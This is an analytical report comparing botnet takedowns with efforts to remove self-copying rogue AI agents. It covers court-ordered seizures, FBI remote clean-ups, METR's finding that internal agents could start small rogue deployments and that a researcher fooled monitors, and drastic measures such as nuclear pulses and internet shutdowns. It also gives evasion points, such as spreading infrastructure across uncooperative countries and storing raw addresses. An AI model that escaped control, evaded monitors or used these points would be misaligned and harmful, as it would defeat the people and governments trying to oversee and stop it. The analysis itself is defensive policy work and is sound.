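A court-ordered domain takeover went badly wrong in 2014. No-IP ran a service that gives a fixed name to computers whose internet address keeps changing. People used it to reach home security cameras and small websites, and criminals used it to keep track of infected machines. On 26 June a judge in Nevada let Microsoft take control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Krebs (2014) reports that Microsoft was supposed to block about 18,400 malicious names under them and let all other traffic through. Microsoft took over the domains on 30 June, but its servers couldn't handle the billions of requests No-IP received each day.

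When Microsoft took over 23 of No-IP's domains in 2014, nearly five million hostnames stopped working, about 270 for every one it had targeted. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports that 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. Microsoft returned 22 of the domains on 2 July and the last one the next day, but some users were offline for nearly a week. The two companies then settled, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

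Microsoft and its critics disagreed over whether it should have warned No-IP. Microsoft told the judge that any notice would let the botnet operators escape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, answered that Microsoft could have told No-IP without alerting No-IP's criminal customers, and that No-IP could then have corrected Microsoft's mistakes before the judge ruled. No-IP says that its abuse desk would have acted on an email and had already banned many of the names on Microsoft's list. That is plausible, though No-IP had an interest in saying so. A private warning makes sense for a company that normally acts on complaints. The Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied ignored most complaints, and such a host might pass the warning on to its customer.

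Rogue agents would probably make up a tiny share of a big cloud company's or model provider's customers, as botnets did at No-IP in 2014. If a court handed control to an outsider who couldn't tell rogue agents from other customers, the damage could be much greater than it was then.

### Changing machines without the owner's consent

In the United States, investigators get the authority to clean strangers' computers remotely from Rule 41, the court rule on search warrants. Until 2016, judges could generally authorise searches only in their own districts, so searching a nationwide botnet might have required warrants from all 94 districts at once. Since December 2016, one judge can authorise remote searches inside and outside the district if the case involves hacking that has damaged computers in five or more districts. Prosecutors treat the malware as property used in a crime, so the FBI can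 "seize" it by deleting it.

| Target | Date | What the FBI did |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | April 2017 | Gave bots new peer lists that led only to its own server |
| Hacked Microsoft Exchange mail servers | April 2021 | Deleted the hackers' remote-access programs from hundreds of servers |
| Cyclops Blink | April 2022 | Removed malware from the devices that gave the orders, without touching the bots |
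| KV botnet, used by the Chinese group Volt Typhoon | Announced January 2024 | Made the malware delete itself from hundreds of routers |
| PlugX | Announced January 2025 | Made the malware delete itself from about 4,200 computers |
| Routers hijacked by Russian military intelligence | April 2026 | Reset the routers' settings and blocked the hackers' way in |

The FBI has gone further over time. With Kelihos, it changed where the bots looked for orders. In 2026, it changed the settings on people's routers, after testing the commands on the same models. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, these changes did not affect normal use, and owners could undo them with a factory reset.

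The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Issue brief* (2016) set out the main objections to the rule before it took effect. The US constitution requires a warrant to describe the place police will search, which is hard to do for thousands of unknown computers. Some of those computers may be abroad, outside the judge's authority. Investigators could choose a sympathetic judge. Breaking into badly maintained machines, such as those in hospitals, could damage them. The Justice Department replied in *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”* (2016) that the change only settled which court would hear the request and left the standard of proof as it was.

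Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, accepts that the operations have apparently had no bad consequences so far, despite fears of damage. He objects to the legal theory behind them, noting that their purpose is security rather than criminal investigation and that a single judge hears only the prosecutors' side. He warns that the same reasoning could let the government delete any code that a prosecutor links to a crime. Edgar wants Congress to pass a law for these operations that would let judges take independent technical advice and would require an audit afterwards.

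European countries act under their own laws. Since 2019, Dutch law has let police, with a judge's approval, hack into devices in serious cases and make data on them inaccessible. German police sent Emotet's bots an uninstaller in 2021. The FBI learned from French agencies how to make PlugX delete itself, according to *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (Schneier, 2025). Europol helps national forces work together but can't make arrests or search computers itself.

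This patchwork leaves some machines untouched. For example, the KV botnet was worldwide, but the FBI cleaned only routers in the United States. If 30% of an agent's copies were in the United States, removing all of them would set back a population that doubles every 24 days by only about 12 days.

### How long it takes

Agencies seldom say when they first understood a botnet, so the starting points below differ and the times are rough. The last column shows how many times larger a population that doubles every 24 days would become over the same period.

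| Operation | From | To | Time | What took the time | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, first versions | Worm appears, 21 November 2008 | Registries agree to block names, 3 February 2009 | 74 days | Nobody was in charge, and someone had to pay for the names | 8 times |
| Conficker C | Reports of new version, 20 February 2009 | Names blocked, 1 April 2009 | 40 days | Reaching over 100 national registries | 3 times |
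| Exchange servers | Microsoft discloses the attacks, 2 March 2021 | Clean-up announced, 13 April 2021 | 42 days | Most owners had the chance to clean up first; the FBI also had its method checked | 3 times |
| Aisuru and Kimwolf | Joint work begins, late 2025 | Seizure, 19 March 2026 | 3–5 months | Mapping the botnets; simultaneous action in three countries | 13–70 times |
| KV botnet | Microsoft identifies Volt Typhoon, May 2023 | Clean-up announced, January 2024 | About 8 months | Not public | About 1,000 times |

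The start date for Aisuru and Kimwolf comes from Akamai (2026), one of about 20 companies and organisations that helped with the takedown. The delay given for the KV botnet is probably an overestimate, because it is counted from when Microsoft identified the hackers, and the botnet they used may not have been mapped by then.

Courts account for little of the delay in takedowns. Microsoft took over No-IP's domains four days after the judge's order. The FBI acted against Qakbot four days after it got its warrant, according to Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely…* (2023). Most of the work comes before the court's approval, and the Justice Department says that a botnet operation often takes months or more to plan. Investigators must gather enough evidence for a warrant and may need records from abroad, which they request through slow official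 channels between governments. They must also keep the plan secret as more people learn of it. Prosecutors often ask judges for permission to delay notifying the owners of infected machines, and for the KV botnet they obtained a delay of up to 60 days.

Finding out who owns a domain adds to the wait. Registrars and registries hide most owners' details, and Interisle, a consultancy, calls the pace at which properly authorized investigators can get them "glacial".

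Takedowns move faster when they depend on one country. According to the Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware*, American authorities seized a few dozen domains in March 2026 in an action against SocksEscort, a service that sold access to hijacked routers. All of the domains were registered in the United States, so American courts could reach them. A capable agent could avoid that weakness by spreading its names, servers and money across countries that rarely help one another.

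### Who could act against rogue AI agents

Model providers and hosting companies can cut off agents under their own terms of service, without a court order. Agents on hacked machines are harder to deal with, because the owners may not know the agents are there and nobody else has a clear right to remove them.

The FBI might use Rule 41 against rogue AI agents, but the rule fits them less well than it fits botnets. It requires an investigation into a particular hacking offence, which covers people who deliberately break into computers or send them harmful code. That requirement would be easy to meet if someone released the agents on purpose. If the agents escaped from a company that never meant them to attack anyone, prosecutors might struggle to say who had committed the crime, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

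The FBI also cleaned the KV, PlugX and Qakbot infections by using the malware's own controls. An independent agent would have no such controls, so the FBI would have to break into each machine another way, with more risk of damage. An agent's largest file might also be a published model that many people use legally. A warrant to delete that file wherever it turned up would delete innocent users' copies too, which makes the objection about vague warrants much stronger for AI agents than for bots.

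Some reporting channels for AI already exist. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice calls for a first report within five days if a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life. Some leading developers agreed in 2025 to share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

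A regulator or another AI company learns of an incident through these channels, but the owners of the machines involved may not, and a regulator can't clean those machines. OpenAI and Hugging Face learned almost by chance that they were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went to a public inbox. ICANN had similar trouble with out-of-date contacts in 2009.

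The people fighting Conficker could work out whose help they needed, because every domain ending has one registry and ICANN keeps a list of them. No comparable list covers the companies that host AI models or rent out GPUs, and anyone with suitable hardware can start such a business without registering with a central body. A working group trying to stop agents that run on a published model would first have to find out which companies to contact.

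## Whether defenders would try harder against rogue AI

Volunteers did much of the work against Conficker, but governments would presumably spend far more on stopping AI agents that were copying themselves out of control. If so, the long survival of some botnets may be a poor guide to how long AI agents would last. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Botnets persist mainly because the people who could remove them treat them as a low priority.
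2. Governments and companies would treat rogue AI agents as a very high priority.
3. Botnet survival is therefore weak evidence that rogue AI agents could survive.

The conclusion follows only if extra effort also removes the infections that ordinary effort leaves behind. If it only removes the easy ones sooner, a small population could still survive a determined campaign.

### A botnet that lasted 16 years

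SocksEscort, which sold access to hijacked routers, fits the first premise well. According to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices*, it ran for about 16 years and infected 369,000 devices in 163 countries. In the March 2026 takedown, authorities seized 34 domains, 23 servers in seven countries and $3.5 million in cryptocurrency.

Authorities could probably have acted sooner. Krebs on Security described the service and the malware behind it in July 2023, 32 months before the seizure. Investigators may have been working on the case for much of that time, so the delay doesn't prove neglect. But US prosecutors listed losses that were small for international cybercrime, such as $1 million from a cryptocurrency customer in New York and $700,000 from a business in Pennsylvania. Sality, which lasted 23 years and stole perhaps $150,000 in cryptocurrency,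 may have seemed even less urgent.

The SocksEscort service lasted 16 years, but most of its infections were much shorter. It had about 8,000 infected routers left in February 2026. If it infected its 369,000 devices at a steady pace, it gained about 63 a day, and keeping 8,000 infected at a time would mean an average infection of about four months. The true average was probably longer, because the network may have been bigger in earlier years and the total may count some devices more than once. Even so, most infections ended long before the police acted, so low priority mainly gave the operators time to keep replacing lost routers.

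### Four targets that drew strong effort

If low priority explains why botnets last, high-priority targets should have disappeared. Four cases from 2020 to 2024 test this.

The TrickBot botnet spread ransomware, and American officials feared that criminals would use it against election systems before the November 2020 vote. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, sent the bots a false configuration that pointed them to their own machines for orders. Microsoft then got a court order against the servers and worked with telecom companies abroad. By 18 October, the defenders had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, including 58 of the 59 the operators had added during the campaign. TrickBot is not known to have disrupted the vote, but it was spreading again within a few months.

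LockBit was a group that rented its ransomware to other criminals. In February 2024, police from ten countries seized its servers and took over its website, but the group had a new site within a week. Britain's National Crime Agency counted 194 criminals using the ransomware before the operation and 69 afterwards. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

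The KV and Raptor Train botnets drew attention because Chinese state-linked hackers used them. US agencies believed the group behind KV was preparing to sabotage American utilities. Raptor Train, which had more than 260,000 devices in mid-2024, helped another group hide its spying. When the FBI took over Raptor Train's servers, the operators flooded the FBI's servers with traffic and tried to move their bots elsewhere. The FBI disabled the malware on the devices anyway, and its director said the operators had then abandoned the network.

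| Target | Effort | Within weeks | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, October 2020 | Military hackers, a court order, telecom and security companies | Most servers down | Among the most common malware in 2021; operators dropped it in early 2022 |
| KV, December 2023 | FBI removed the malware from hundreds of US routers | Operators tried to reinfect routers, then went quiet | Security researchers reported the same hackers rebuilding in November 2024 |
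| LockBit, February 2024 | Police from ten countries; arrests, sanctions, a $10 million reward | New website | Much smaller for at least a year; new version in September 2025 |
| Raptor Train, September 2024 | FBI took over the servers and disabled the malware; later sanctions on a Chinese company | Operators gave up the network | No known return |

In all four cases, the effort cut the operators off from at least part of what they had built. Only Raptor Train seems to have disappeared permanently, and the hackers who used it remained free. TrickBot's operators lost about a month of normal business.

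These results probably understate how useful extra effort is, because police put the most work into groups with money, staff and backup plans, and those groups are the best at recovering. Rustock and Coreflood never came back after smaller operations, but that doesn't mean smaller operations work better. Comparing one target before and after the effort is fairer, and by that measure LockBit's loss of almost two-thirds of its customers is a large effect. Strong effort made LockBit much smaller without ending it, which is close to what Qu and colleagues expect for AI agents.

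This was partly because police couldn't reach most of the operators, however high a priority they made it. The main figures behind TrickBot and LockBit were in Russia, and the hackers who used KV and Raptor Train worked from China. Police did catch one of LockBit's developers, in Israel.

Countries that shelter cybercriminals might protect rogue AI agents less. Russian authorities have often left cybercriminals alone as long as their victims were abroad, and many Russian-speaking groups write their malware to skip computers in the region. A rogue agent would have no such arrangement and might attack machines in every country, so governments that shelter criminals would have their own reasons to remove it. There is some precedent for cooperation, as China's domain registry helped against the Conficker worm. But a government might want to capture a working copy of the agent, or suspect that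 the agents were a rival's weapon.

Defenders would also have to sustain their effort. Suppose there are 1,000 of the agents from the earlier example, which copy themselves every 10 days and last 14 days on average. If a campaign doubles the removal rate, about 76 copies are left after 60 days. If defenders then turn to other problems and removal returns to its old rate, the population is back at 1,000 about 90 days later. To eliminate the agents, defenders would have to keep up the doubled rate for roughly 160 days, and for most of that time the problem would look nearly solved. The TrickBot campaign had a natural end date, the election, and some national registries eventually stopped blocking Conficker's domain names.

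### What would make rogue AI a priority

A single confirmed population of independent agents would probably get more attention than any botnet has. But the second premise assumes that defenders know what they are dealing with, and OpenAI took almost two months after the first warning sign to work that out about its own agents.

Defenders may give no priority to agents that do no visible harm. An agent that rents a server, pays its bills and publishes blog posts gives nobody a reason to complain. If a hosting company did find it, the company would probably just close the account, because one unsupervised agent isn't an emergency. Each company could reasonably do this with its own few copies without learning how many others there were.

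Early copies would also look like customers' legitimate agents. To treat a server as part of an outbreak, defenders would have to show that no person was in charge of it, and someone who had released the agent to make money might claim to be in charge. The longer this took to settle, the more the agents could spread. In the same example, ten copies would become about 1,900 in six months if defenders made no extra effort to remove them.

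Visible harm would bring attention quickly, but not necessarily to AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises of about two hours each at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played the US president's national security team. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through systems worldwide, without communicating or showing any clear motive.

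The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government that had mobilised against China would find it hard to ask for its help a week later. So even if an attack by AI agents immediately got the highest priority, the response could make the agents harder to remove.

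Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of them. Private companies own most of the machines involved, and many of the robots may come from abroad. Participants in one exercise also pointed out that the agents might have compromised the phone and data networks officials would use to organise the response.

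Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible at that stage. This is weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis, because Smith and colleagues wrote the worldwide spread into the scenario. They also chose the one-week delay before anyone identified the AI agents, so the exercises don't show how long attribution would take. About two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts, not current or former officials. In all four exercises, people who agreed the crisis was urgent still couldn't settle on a response until they knew its cause, which is a more useful finding.

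Governments might also recognise an outbreak sooner than the scenario suggests. AI companies now know that their agents can break into other organisations, and investigators of an unexplained attack are more likely than in 2025 to consider an AI agent as the cause. A developer that noticed its model escaping could tell governments directly. The second premise therefore seems likely to hold once defenders have identified a rogue population, and much less likely in the months before that.

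### A high-priority effort inside an AI company

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the closest thing to a direct assessment of determined removal, a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents used inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

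METR drew on benchmarks, open-ended challenge tasks, reports of past incidents and private information from the companies. Agents were noticeably worse at stealth and at predicting an opponent's actions than at writing software. They also relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a company has a good chance of catching a plan by reading that reasoning.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Since current models can't do hard tasks without such notes, METR judged that they would find it very hard to disable the monitors.

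The finding only partly supports the low-priority argument, because METR considered what would happen if a company made removal a priority, not whether it would. The finding also concerns agents on a company's own machines, where defenders have records and controls they would lack against independent copies.

The attack on Hugging Face came a few months after METR's assessment and fits it fairly well, since OpenAI stopped most of the activity quickly once it treated the agents as an emergency. But nothing suggests that the agents were trying to survive, so the attack didn't really test the second half of METR's conclusion.

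The assessment will also become outdated quickly. METR, as quoted in Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, limits it to agents "as of February and March 2026" and warns that the risk could increase rapidly without stronger alignment, security and monitoring. Newer models may be better at hiding, and defenders may have improved their monitoring.

### Options of last resort

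A government that regarded rogue agents as a threat to its survival could go much further than any botnet takedown. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three measures, chosen because they could in principle work worldwide and the United States might be able to use them alone at short notice.

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, which induces about 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, but each explosion produces a field close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time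 to recover between them.

A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. Without setting off such a weapon, nobody can find out how much equipment would fail. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the option would probably never meet all the conditions for its use.

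Shutting down the internet would make it harder for agents to copy themselves and coordinate. One method is to have the largest network operators stop announcing the routes that other networks use to reach them. No official list of those operators exists, and most are probably outside the United States.

Another method is to shut down the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more practical because only twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the rest in allied countries. However, many other servers keep copies of the records, so it might take a day for most lookups to fail. An agent could also avoid the problem by storing numerical addresses.

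Physically cutting the connections would be harder to get around but much more difficult to carry out. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but a slower internet would survive on other routes.

Even a complete internet shutdown wouldn't delete any copies. It would stop API-dependent agents, but agents that carry their own weights could keep running and start spreading again when the connection returned. If a shutdown stopped all copying and defenders kept removing copies at the rate in the earlier example, so that each lasted 14 days on average, a population of 1,000 would take about 105 days to die out. Removal would probably be slower with the internet down, and few countries could go without it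 for three months.

Vermeer describes two kinds of program that defenders could use against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across the internet and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, mainly because defenders could run them on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered devices. They are also the most speculative. A program with enough freedom to outmanoeuvre a capable rogue AI may be hard to control, and one with strict limits may lose.

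Rival versions of Mirai removed one another from cameras, which is a rough precedent for releasing a program to hunt rogue AI. But the cameras stayed infected, and the winning version was no easier to remove. Governments that released a hunter program would also be breaking into machines in countries that had not agreed to it. The FBI avoided this in the KV operation by cleaning only American routers.

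All three measures are meant for a worldwide emergency. Vermeer deliberately left out more local steps, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, which he notes would probably be better wherever defenders knew which machines to target. He argues that governments should agree on such responses with other countries in advance, since a country acting alone in a hurry would have mostly bad options.

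The disruption these measures would cause also limits the second premise. A government might accept a long internet outage to stop agents that were destroying its power grid, but not to remove the last few hundred copies of an agent that sent spam. As defenders removed agents and the harm fell, the most drastic measures would become harder to justify, and defenders would be left with the complaints, warrants and account bans they already use against botnets.
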